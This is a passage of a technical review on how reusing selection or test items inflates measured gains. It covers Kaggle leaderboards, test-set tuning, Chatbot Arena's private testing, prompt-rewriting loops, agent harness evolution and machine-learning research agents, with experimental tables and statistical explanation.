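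The researchers then looked at the top tenth of submissions by public score, where selection bias should be largest. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the public and private scores differed by at most about a point. The public score was higher in one of them, an insurance contest with almost 60,000 public items, while the private score was higher in another, on speech recognition.

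A more sensitive test by Roelofs and colleagues found some irregularity. For each submission, they calculated the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one under a random split. Unusually large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions, less common among all submissions and least common among each team's first submissions, which is the order selection would produce. However, the test treats submissions as independent, and many teams use the same software, so related submissions can produce clusters of large gaps by chance.

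Five of the 34 competitions had large average gaps. One was the competition with the faulty split, and the other four had very little test data: 90 public items, 209 private items, 100 private items, and about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have widened it. They suggest using at least 10,000 test items as protection. But a prompt search on 300 questions resembles these outliers more than it resembles the other competitions.

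### Why so little overfitting

The leaderboard principle, that researchers respond only to clear improvements, is one explanation for this record. Three others concern the models and the tasks.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. The figure would be 62% if models of the same accuracy made their mistakes independently. The scores of similar models tend to be too high or too low together, so testing another one adds less risk that some score is far off.

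The usual guarantee for models chosen in advance covers up to 257,397 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images, with every score within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for similarity between the models raises this number about fourfold, but for a fixed number of models it narrows the margin of error by only about 5%. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest, the guarantee covers about 100 million models.

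Models found by automated searches are also similar. Mania and colleagues ran an architecture search, in which a program looks for better network designs, on CIFAR-10. Both 20 random designs and the 20 best-scoring ones agreed on more than 97% of images. But a guarantee for an adaptive search must cover every model the search might try after any sequence of scores. Similarity helps only if all those models fall into a few groups of near copies. In the earlier example of light rewrites that keep 90% of the incumbent's answers, the candidates are very similar, yet the score climbs because each round keeps a few more lucky answers.

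**Many classes make guessing harder.** Feldman and colleagues proved this effect for deliberate attacks. It depends on uncertainty about the label, so it weakens once a good model has narrowed the choices. Observational evidence suggests that having many classes is not essential for avoiding overfitting. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, yet CIFAR-10 models show no more sign of overfitting. Public and private scores also mostly matched in the forty Kaggle competitions that used a measure designed for two-class problems.

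Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021 that **good methods have short descriptions**. They count the bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field as it stood before the test set existed. As with an operator's short answers, *b* bits allow at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> models. On 50,000 images, the margin is about 6 points for 500 bits and about 8 points for 1,000. A standard network with a few well-known settings has a short description, unlike the coin-flip attacker's final vote. The margin is still wider than the difference between most neighboring models, and it depends on what the expert is assumed to know. Researchers have since tested the idea on AI agents.

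### Tuning every model on the test set

The replications rely on tuning that researchers had already done. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did the tuning themselves to compare it with an honest alternative. Many developers already tune on the same items they use to report scores. For example, GLUE, a set of language tasks, keeps its official test labels hidden, and the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version that scored best on the development set and reported that score.

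For each of five benchmarks, Fregonara and colleagues took eight models and repeated the following steps 30 times:

1. Draw a training set at random from the pool of data, and split the unused items into equal validation and test halves.
2. Train the model with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Pick the version that scores best on the validation half, and separately the one that scores best on the test half.
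4. Compare the two versions' scores on the test half.

This made 36,000 trained models in all. Because the two halves are interchangeable, the average difference in the last step estimates inflation.

| Benchmark | Test items | Average inflation | Range across the eight models | Average ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 points | 1.3 to 2.8 | unchanged |
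| MNIST-1D (digits as one-dimensional signals) | 736 | 1.1 points | 0.7 to 1.6 | unchanged |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 750 | 1.3 points | 1.0 to 1.6 | one neighboring pair swaps |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 0.2 to 0.9 | one neighboring pair swaps |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 0.1 to 0.2 | unchanged |

The smallest test set had the most inflation, and the largest had the least. On RTE, 30 equally good and independent candidates would have produced about 4.2 points of inflation, more than twice what the real settings produced. For 35 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

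The rankings held up because every model gained about the same amount. They were averaged over 30 runs, which hides some changes in order within single runs. In those, tuning on the test half reversed between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, while drawing new data reversed between 2.5 and 7.2. Unfair comparisons did change the rankings. When one model was tuned on the test half and its rivals on the validation half, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor.

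Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new test set that Recht and colleagues built. The models picked on the test half averaged 86.12% and those picked on the validation half averaged 86.16%, so the advantage of picking on the test half disappeared on new images.

All 30 combinations were drawn before anyone saw a score, so the experiment measures the winner's curse from one round of 30 candidates and provides little evidence about adaptive overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that searches building on earlier results could inflate scores more.

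### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard shows only the entries that developers publish. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous language models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one language model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

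*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several private variants to the real site and gained an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

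Those cases involve different kinds of advantage. When the models are identical, any advantage is luck. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of ten copies would lead a typical copy by about 10 points. With 300 votes each, it would lead by about 31 points. Ten variants could produce a gain of 100 points only if they received very few votes or if voters liked some more than others. If voters do prefer some variants, the published model is better at winning votes, and the unfairness is that other developers had fewer tries.

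LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that it invites every developer to submit models for testing and that a developer is not treated unfairly when another submits more. That addresses the complaint about access but does not remove the luck in a selected score. Scoring the released model only on new votes, without those from the private tests, would remove it.

Outsiders usually can't tell how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many private tries it would take before a published lead is no longer statistically convincing. They use 27 tries as a reference because Meta tested 27 Llama 4 variants before one release. The result depends on how similar the variants are, and under their assumptions, 27 similar variants need the same correction as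 5 to 19 independent ones.

Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages results from several benchmarks. Only three leads were larger than chance would readily explain, so correcting for selection among variants made no difference to most claims. One of these leads, for third place, would lose its support if the developer had chosen among three variants.

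Yang and Chen's results also qualify the argument from similarity. Five variants of one model had a correlation of 0.90 across all the items of two benchmarks, but the correlation between their leaderboard scores was only 0.46. The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and the smaller one, with 1,319 mathematics problems against 14,042 general questions, accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average. Models that look nearly identical across all items can therefore have quite independent random errors in the score that decides their rank. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation between leaderboard scores rose to 0.92. Like the ordinary guarantee, their method does not cover variants that a developer designed in response to earlier scores.

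### Benchmarks that renew their items

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, adds questions based on recent material, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. Replacing questions also limits how long developers can adapt to one version, though they can still adapt to it while it is in use. Allouah and Duchi found that an attacker who tuned to LiveBench's archived results produced many false winners.

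Refreshing a benchmark makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 62% on the spring version and model B scores 58% on the autumn version. If A would score 55% on the autumn questions, B is 3 points better on the same questions. These shifts can be large. The same models' results differed by as much as 14 points across the three ImageNet sets, which were drawn from one pool of photographs.

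On ImageNet and MNIST, rankings carried over to new items much better than scores did, which supports rerunning older models on the new items. The work grows with every model operators keep, and it cannot be done for models that developers have withdrawn. Anchor items, which are old questions kept in the new version, link versions with less work, but they bring back the risk of adaptation.

### What the record can't show about automated search

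A program may be able to query its selection set safely thousands of times, and the number of queries alone doesn't rule that out. The speech-recognition contest on Kaggle received 24,263 submissions for 3,171 public items, almost eight per item, and its top submissions did better on the private items than on the public ones. A search that makes 3,000 queries on 300 items has a similar ratio.

However, how much a search can gain by luck depends on the number of items. At an accuracy of 70%, a score has a standard error of 0.8 points on 3,171 items and 2.6 points on 300. Prompt search also differs from Kaggle, where submissions came from many teams, each working from its own results, and a participant saw one public score per submission. A prompt search uses all its queries on successive revisions of one prompt, may accept a gain of one question, and often shows the questions that the current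 best prompt got wrong to the model that proposes new prompts.

The replications are also limited because they test only published models. They leave out the variants that developers tried and dropped, so they can't show how many scores influenced each published model or how many discoveries researchers missed because of reuse. A new ImageNet test set can show whether the surviving models' scores are too high, but not whether researchers abandoned a better model because an incumbent had scored well by luck.

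Answering that would require knowing how the field would have developed if researchers had received fresh photographs every year. For a prompt search, an experimenter can make the equivalent comparison by running the same program many times from the same starting prompt, reusing items in some runs and drawing fresh ones in others.

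## Controlled experiments on loops that rewrite prompts and agent programs

A developer can rerun a prompt search many times from the same starting prompt and change only the selection set. Hu and Tang did this with language models that rewrite their own instructions, and scored the results on 600 held-out questions per task.

### The pre-registered study

Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question", and ran for 20 rounds. In each round a model read the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program scored these on the same selection set every round and replaced the current instruction with the best one if that scored higher (*greedy acceptance*).

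Hu and Tang tested the loops on three tasks: sorting TREC questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they seek, sorting Banking77 messages from bank customers into 77 intents, and solving grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 did all three tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter version did only TREC, which made four settings. In each setting, they ran greedy loops with 16, 64 and 256 selection items, and loops that used stricter acceptance rules with 16 and 64 selection items. They ran every variant with eight random seeds.

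They fixed the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished, and list this among their deviations from the plan.

### Reported and real gains

The table shows the greedy loops. The real gain is the final instruction's held-out accuracy minus the starting instruction's, and the inflation is the final instruction's. All figures are in points, averaged over eight seeds.

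| Setting | Real gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. The earlier formula for the best of several candidates suggests that sixteen times as many items should cut the inflation to a quarter if the candidates are equally good, and to a sixteenth if they differ by much more than the noise. The formula covers only one round on new items, but the reductions in all four settings are within this range, from fourfold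 on GSM8K to about twelvefold on TREC.

More items also led to better instructions on TREC, where the real gain rose by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K it rose by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2, and no loop gained more than 3.1 points on average. The logs were most misleading for Banking77 loops with 16 items, where selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. An exploratory study had suggested that such loops cause a real loss of accuracy on this task, but that loss did not recur in the new runs.

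The larger set requires sixteen times as many scored answers per loop, 20,480 instead of 1,280. For comparison with the loop's gains on TREC, Hu and Tang also wrote an instruction by hand that defines all 50 labels. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17.3 points, nearly as much as the loop did with 256 items, but raised the 1.5B model's by less than a point.

### Most rewrites after the first do harm

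In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate, including those the loop rejected, on the held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round candidates beat the starting instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the Qwen2.5 rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using stronger models to propose rewrites changed these figures little.

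The selection set was a poor measure of which rewrites were good. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the best candidate's measured lead over its round's average was real.

A newer and stronger model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 37 to 39 points on TREC with every size of selection set, essentially all of it in the first round. Hu and Tang therefore restarted its loops from a competent instruction taken from an earlier run. With 16 selection items, selection-set accuracy then rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, selection-set accuracy rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points and held-out accuracy by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these eight seeds after seeing the results of the first half, and call the combined tests exploratory. Still, the pattern is what one would expect as a search matures, because once the easy improvements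 are gone, luck makes up most of the gain measured on a small selection set.

### Lock-in

The loops mostly did not decline from round to round, even though harmful rewrites were common. The likely reason is lock-in, where an incumbent's lucky score keeps challengers from replacing it.

On a selection set of 16 questions, each question is worth 6.25 points. The incumbent's inflation, measured relative to the starting instruction's, averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6, or about two lucky answers, in rounds 11 to 20. A new candidate with none of that luck would have to be truly 13.6 points better to tie with the incumbent on average, and very few rewrites are that much better. The 32 greedy loops with 16 questions accepted only 69 rewrites in total, about two per loop, so inflation levelled off. In the idealized chain of light rewrites, it kept climbing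 because each candidate kept nearly all of the incumbent's answers.

The accepted rewrites also fit this account. When a loop accepts a rewrite, the gain is overstated by exactly the increase in the incumbent's inflation. Rewrites accepted in the first round, before the selection set had influenced anything, overstated their gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items. The selection model predicts 9.0, though it was off by as much as 5.9 points in single settings. Rewrites accepted later, against an incumbent that had already won on the same items, overstated their gain by 5.2 points, whereas the model would predict 9.7 on new items. The incumbent's luck on the reused items raises the score a challenger must beat, so a winning challenger adds less luck beyond the incumbent's.

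It is harder to tell whether lock-in made the loops miss any real improvements. In the runs that scored every candidate, which used 256 selection items, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%. Almost all of these late held-out improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 600 questions, so the gap is weak evidence that the loop rejected many good rewrites. The share that improved by more than 1.8 points fell to 2.3%, close to the 1.7% on the selection set. Hu and Tang did not run an experiment that isolates the mechanism.

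### A new selection set every round

If lock-in hurt performance, drawing new items each round should help, because the incumbent would no longer benefit from a lucky score on earlier items. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, the 1.5B model on TREC with 64 items, 25 rounds and three seeds.

| | Reused items | New items every round |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites accepted, all three runs | 16 | 33 |
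| Harmful among them | 4 | 13 |
| Final real gain | 21.3 points | 14.4 points |
| Final inflation | 6.9 points | 6.0 points |

The loops with new items accepted twice as many changes and ended 7 points lower. The selection model predicts this decline when most proposals are harmful and only chance determines which of them look good. The final scores of these loops were nearly as inflated, because the last comparison still favored whichever candidate scored well by chance on the latest 64 items.

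The experiment had only three runs per variant in one setting, so the difference in the share of harmful changes could easily be due to chance. The runs also belong to the exploratory study, in which the proposing model took its examples of failures from the selection set, so new items changed the examples it received as well as how the program scored its proposals. The loops with new items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from, 2.3 per round against 3.1. The experiment does show that fresh items alone don't prevent harmful changes when the acceptance rule takes any measured improvement.

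### Stricter acceptance rules

Since greedy loops accept changes that do harm, Hu and Tang tested three rules that demand more evidence.

- *McNemar's test* looks only at the questions on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree, and asks whether the candidate wins more of them than a fair coin would. With the usual 5% threshold, it needs at least five wins and no losses.
- A *Bayes gate* starts from a pilot run that shows how good rewrites usually are in that setting. It accepts a candidate only if its estimated true gain, after allowing for the pilot and the noise, is positive.
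- *Select-then-confirm* is the earlier rule that tests each round's winner on the half of the selection set not used to pick it.

None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, McNemar's test accepted three rewrites in 32 loops. That did no harm on Banking77, where there was little to gain, but on TREC it scored 7.4 points below greedy with the small model and 12.3 below with the larger one. The Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy on average, with a standard error of 1.1, and did significantly worse on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy, and on TREC with the 7B model it scored below greedy in all eight pairs of runs. The study had a good chance of detecting an average benefit of 3.2 points from the gate. A smaller benefit remains possible in principle, but the measured effect was negative.

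The rules had looked better on single decisions. Hu and Tang re-scored the candidates from recorded searches on newly drawn items, one decision at a time, and scored each decision by its effect on held-out questions. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful. With 128 items, its advantage shrank to 0.08 points.

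A plausible reason this didn't carry over is that greedy loops were already rejecting nearly every rewrite after the first few rounds, because the incumbent's score was inflated. This lock-in left a strict rule few bad decisions to prevent. The rule mainly affects the first rounds, when the incumbent's score has no accumulated luck and good rewrites are common, so it blocks useful changes.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

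Hu and Tang also tested how reliable validation scores are when two widely used prompt optimizers use them to choose prompts. Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts. The table shows GEPA's results after 1,000 scored answers, averaged over five seeds. The reported gain is the improvement on GEPA's validation set.

| Task | Validation items | Reported gain | Real gain |
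|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The gains reported with 16 items were badly overstated, but the prompts selected using 16 items were as good as those selected using 256. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this bias does not affect them.

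The small set did so well because a full validation pass takes 16 scored answers instead of 256, so the same number of answers allows far more search. After 1,000 answers, GEPA with 256 items had found only three candidates and had asked the larger model to revise a prompt about a tenth as often as with 16 items. After 2,250 answers, its pool held 9 prompts with 256 items and 91 with 16. The real gains with 256 and 16 items were 19.0 and 18.5 points on TREC, and 0.8 and 3.7 points on Banking77, a difference that could be chance.

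Under the selection model, testing more candidates on fewer items finds a better winner when the candidates differ widely in true ability, but a worse one when they are all about equally good. The true lead of the top-scoring of *K* candidates over the average one is κ<sub>*K*</sub> *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the spread of true ability, *e* is the noise in a candidate's score and κ<sub>*K*</sub> is the multiplier for the best of *K*. For example, a search could test 91 candidates on 16 items each, with *e* at 7 points, or 9 candidates on 256 items each, with *e* at 1.75. If true ability has a spread of 7 points, roughly that of the rewrites on TREC, the winner's true lead is 12 points with the small set and 10 with the large one. If the spread is only 2 points, the leads are 1.4 and 2.2. The calculation does not account for GEPA building new prompts from earlier winners.

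MIPROv2 lacks this compensation because it writes all its candidate instructions at the start. In these experiments it wrote 16 and spent 24 trials looking for the best, each on the full validation set. On TREC, the returned prompt's true gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set gave the better prompt in all five seeds. The gains measured on the validation sets were much closer, at 12.1 points with 256 items and 11.2 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 reported a gain of 5.0 points for prompts that were actually 1.6 points worse than the starting one. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and the program kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

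### A 64-item audit

The gains measured by the loops were therefore unreliable even where the search worked. Hu and Tang tested a simple correction that scores the starting instruction and the current one on a few items the loop never uses for selection. They simulated this by taking these items from one half of the held-out set and checking the estimated gain against the other half. The table gives the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical error, in the estimated gain after 19 rounds.

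| Estimate of the gain | Extra scored answers | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The loop's own scores, shrunk for luck | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the loops overstated their gain by 10.8 points on average. The 64-item audit removed this bias and cut the error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the loop's nominal budget. That error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. When a loop already selected on 256 items, its own score was more accurate than a 64-item audit, because its remaining bias was smaller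 than the audit's noise.

### Loops that rewrite agent programs

Hu and Tang's loops edit a short instruction for a single-step task. Several systems now let a model rewrite the entire *harness* of an AI agent, which is much larger. The harness is the program around the agent's model, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for recovering from errors.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, questioned whether the reported gains come from better programs or from repeated attempts. A search that runs five versions of a harness on every task gets five tries at each, and the original harness would also solve more tasks with five tries. They therefore gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands, and ran three models. When the methods could see the results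 of the tasks' automatic tests, five separate attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, five successive attempts that each learned from the last solved 87.1%, and the five versions from harness evolution solved 79.0%. In a single attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7% and the original 67.6%.

Wang and colleagues then split the tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for testing. On the test tasks, the evolved harness and the original both solved 63.2% on average. They attribute this to severe overfitting. But the harness had gained only about two points on the search tasks, so there was little gain to lose, and 34 tasks are too few to detect a real improvement of that size. The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that this search found nothing of value on this benchmark.

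Harness evolution did much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, letting the agent revise its harness as it played raised one model's score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. The agent wrote its own tools, such as one that compares successive frames of the game. Each revised harness was used only on the game it came from, and the score was the best one reached, so the result shows that an agent can adapt to one game but not whether its changes would help on another.

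*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports improvement on new tasks. Nine models each had up to 20 rounds to improve a bare harness for a fixed agent, using 160 validation tasks of web search, office work and general assistance. On 448 other tasks, the starting harness scored 29.7, and the nine models' final versions all scored higher, by 6.2 to 16.6 points. These gains are far larger than on Terminal-Bench, and the choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which better harnesses had tended to score higher in a trial. Their starting harness could also do little except run shell commands, whereas Wang and colleagues suspect that a shell is all an agent needs for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks it can solve.

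The paper also reports that models found good designs early and then damaged them with later edits. Its published scores suggest this but don't prove it. For all nine models, the best validation score so far, averaged over the rounds, was 0.3 to 7.8 points higher than the final held-out score. Late harmful edits would produce such a gap, because the benchmark tests the last version instead of the best one, but so would selection bias. In a separate test with two models, doubling the budget raised the held-out score, so later rounds were not harmful on balance. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

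Edits to *skills*, the written guides that an agent consults while it works, follow a similar course. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tracked 388 candidate skills across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Only 55 set a new best on the validation set, 38 of them in the first four rounds. Stopping after round four would still have missed six of the 11 skills that the search finally chose, which first appeared in rounds 6 to 9. Nine of the 11 improved test performance. By the published scores, the average gain was 17.6 points on the validation set and 12.6 on the test set, so about 70% of the validation gain carried over. In the worst case, one model's new skill for a mathematics benchmark gained 5.7 points in validation and lost 6.6 on the test.

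Some papers report only the equivalent of the first of those two figures as their main result. *CoTrace* (2026), which alternates between improving a harness and training the model inside it, accepts a change if it fixes more tasks than it breaks on a fixed set of 102. Its main result, a rise from 78 solved tasks to 88, is measured on the same set. *CoTrace* calls this set held-out because neither the training data nor the harness proposals come from it, but it is a selection set because it decides every acceptance. Repeated runs differ by about two tasks, so a rise of ten is unlikely to be noise alone. The paper's outside tests use different benchmarks, so they don't show how much of the rise would remain on new tasks from the same source.

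### Re-testing the finalists

Researchers can retest a search's finalists before choosing a winner. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this in a search over reward functions, the formulas that determine which behavior a reinforcement-learning program learns to repeat. The search used no language model, and the noise came from the random seeds of the training runs, not from the choice of questions. One search method, CMA-ES, used earlier scores to decide where to search next, while the other drew 120 candidates at random. Metoyer scored each candidate on three seeds for each of two tasks, then ran the best three from each method on ten new seeds per task.

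| Finalist | Search score | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

On the new seeds, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random-search finalists rose, reversing the ranking of the two methods. A winner's curse explains the falls, but it predicts that the best of 120 random candidates should fall as well. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have been easier than some of the old ones, or that differences between the computers added noise, but tested neither idea. If the new seeds were easier for every candidate, luck had raised the CMA-ES finalists' original scores by more than their falls suggest.

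The second ranking was not final either. Metoyer trained the best re-tested candidate from each method with 20 more seeds per task. The CMA-ES candidate showed no statistically significant advantage on the two original tasks. On a third task that the search had never used, it scored 0.457 and the random-search candidate scored 0.298.

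## Experiments with AI agents that do machine-learning research

While a prompt search edits one short text, an AI research agent gets a dataset and a goal, then repeatedly writes a program that trains a model, runs it and uses the score to improve it, often for a day or more. Many researchers test such agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent submits predictions for test items whose answers it can't see, and the benchmark compares them with the human leaderboard to award bronze, silver or gold medals. To decide what to submit, the agent has to hold back part of the training data and score its programs on that part.

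### Good programs that the agents did not submit

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, gave several agents 24 hours on each of 22 competitions. Each agent repeatedly picked a program from its collection of candidates, revised it and added the result to the collection. Each program computed its own validation score by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. At the end, the agent submitted the program with the best validation score.

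AIDE is an agent that always revises its best program so far. Its medal rate, as estimated from validation scores, kept rising through the 24 hours, but its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

Toledo and colleagues next gave the agents the test scores, which no competitor has. Using the scores only to pick the final submission from a finished search raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. Using them to steer the search as well did not raise it further for the two agents with more exploratory search methods. For two agents that always revise the current best program, using the scores for both purposes raised the rate by 15 to 17 points, and more than 60% of that gain came from the final choice alone. So the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted.

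These figures overstate what a better selection rule could recover because of a winner's curse: the same test score picks the winner and decides its medal. The same bias affects a remedy the team tried, which took the three programs with the best validation scores and counted the one that did best on the test. That added about 10 points, but some of the gain comes from having three tries.

Toledo and colleagues called the problem systematic overfitting. The evidence fits two explanations. The search may have adapted to its validation data, which would call for new data, or the validation scores may have been noisy from the start, which would call for better measurements.

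### A fixed split with hidden labels

In March 2026, several of the same researchers returned to the question in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), suspecting that the scores themselves were unreliable. In the earlier agents, each program chose its own validation split, ran its own scoring code and reported its own result. A program could score well because it had drawn an easy split or because its scoring code had a bug. In one case, such a bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, and the search built on the faulty program from then on.

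Their new agent, AIRA2, follows a procedure they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. Before the search, the system splits the labeled data at random, once. It puts 80% in a training set, 10% in a search split and 10% in a final-selection split. Every program in every run uses the same split.
2. The agent sees the labels of the training set only.
3. When the agent hands in a program, a separate process scores it on the search split and returns only the score. These scores steer the search.
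4. When the search ends, the scores on the final-selection split decide which program to submit.

The team compared AIRA2 with a version that let the agent choose its own data splits and report its own scores, on 30 competitions with three runs each. The table gives the percentile rank, roughly the share of human entries that the agent beat.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, hidden labels, outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
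| Splits and scores left to the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

According to the paper's text, removing the procedure lowered the score by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The scores in the table give slightly larger drops of 15.0 and 19.7 points. Either way, the agent that scored itself did not improve with two more days of search.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues used the two 10% splits to test whether reuse caused the decline in earlier agents. If the search had fitted its programs to the items in the search split, choosing the final program by its score on that split should have given worse test results than choosing it by its score on items the search had never used. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving over time under both rules. They concluded that an inconsistent evaluation procedure, not memorized data, caused the decline.

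The timing supports them. The agent that scored itself was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, too early for adaptation over a long search to explain the gap. But the procedure makes several changes at once: it fixes the split, standardizes the scoring code, hides the labels and separates the final choice from the search. The experiment does not show how much each change contributes. Hiding the labels, for example, also stops an agent from training on its validation items by mistake.

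The agents also used the search split lightly. On compute-heavy tasks, an agent with one graphics processor tests only about 1 to 20 programs a day, and AIRA2 ran eight agents in parallel. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power. Even with the procedure, the submitted program ranked about four percentile points below the program with the best test score, though part of that gap comes from luck in that score.

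### Why separate splits add noise

Suppose an agent scores 50 programs on 1,000 validation items each, and the programs' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score then has a standard error of 1.26 points.

If every program draws its own 1,000 items, all of that error affects the comparison. By the earlier formula for the best of *K* candidates, the top-scoring program is actually 1.4 points better than the average program, but its measured lead is 2.2 points too large. If the programs all share the same 1,000 items and 80% of the variance in their errors is shared, the error specific to each program falls to 0.57 points. The top-scoring program is then actually 2.0 points better than average, and its measured lead is only 0.6 points too large.

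An agent that chooses its own splits therefore picks worse programs and is more confident in them. Full cross-validation would avoid much of this because it scores every program on every training item, but these agents wrote their own validation code and could change the procedure from one program to the next.

None of this is evidence against using fresh items, because the agent's new splits reshuffled the same labeled data. The agent also compared the incumbent's score on a favorable split with its challengers' scores on other splits.

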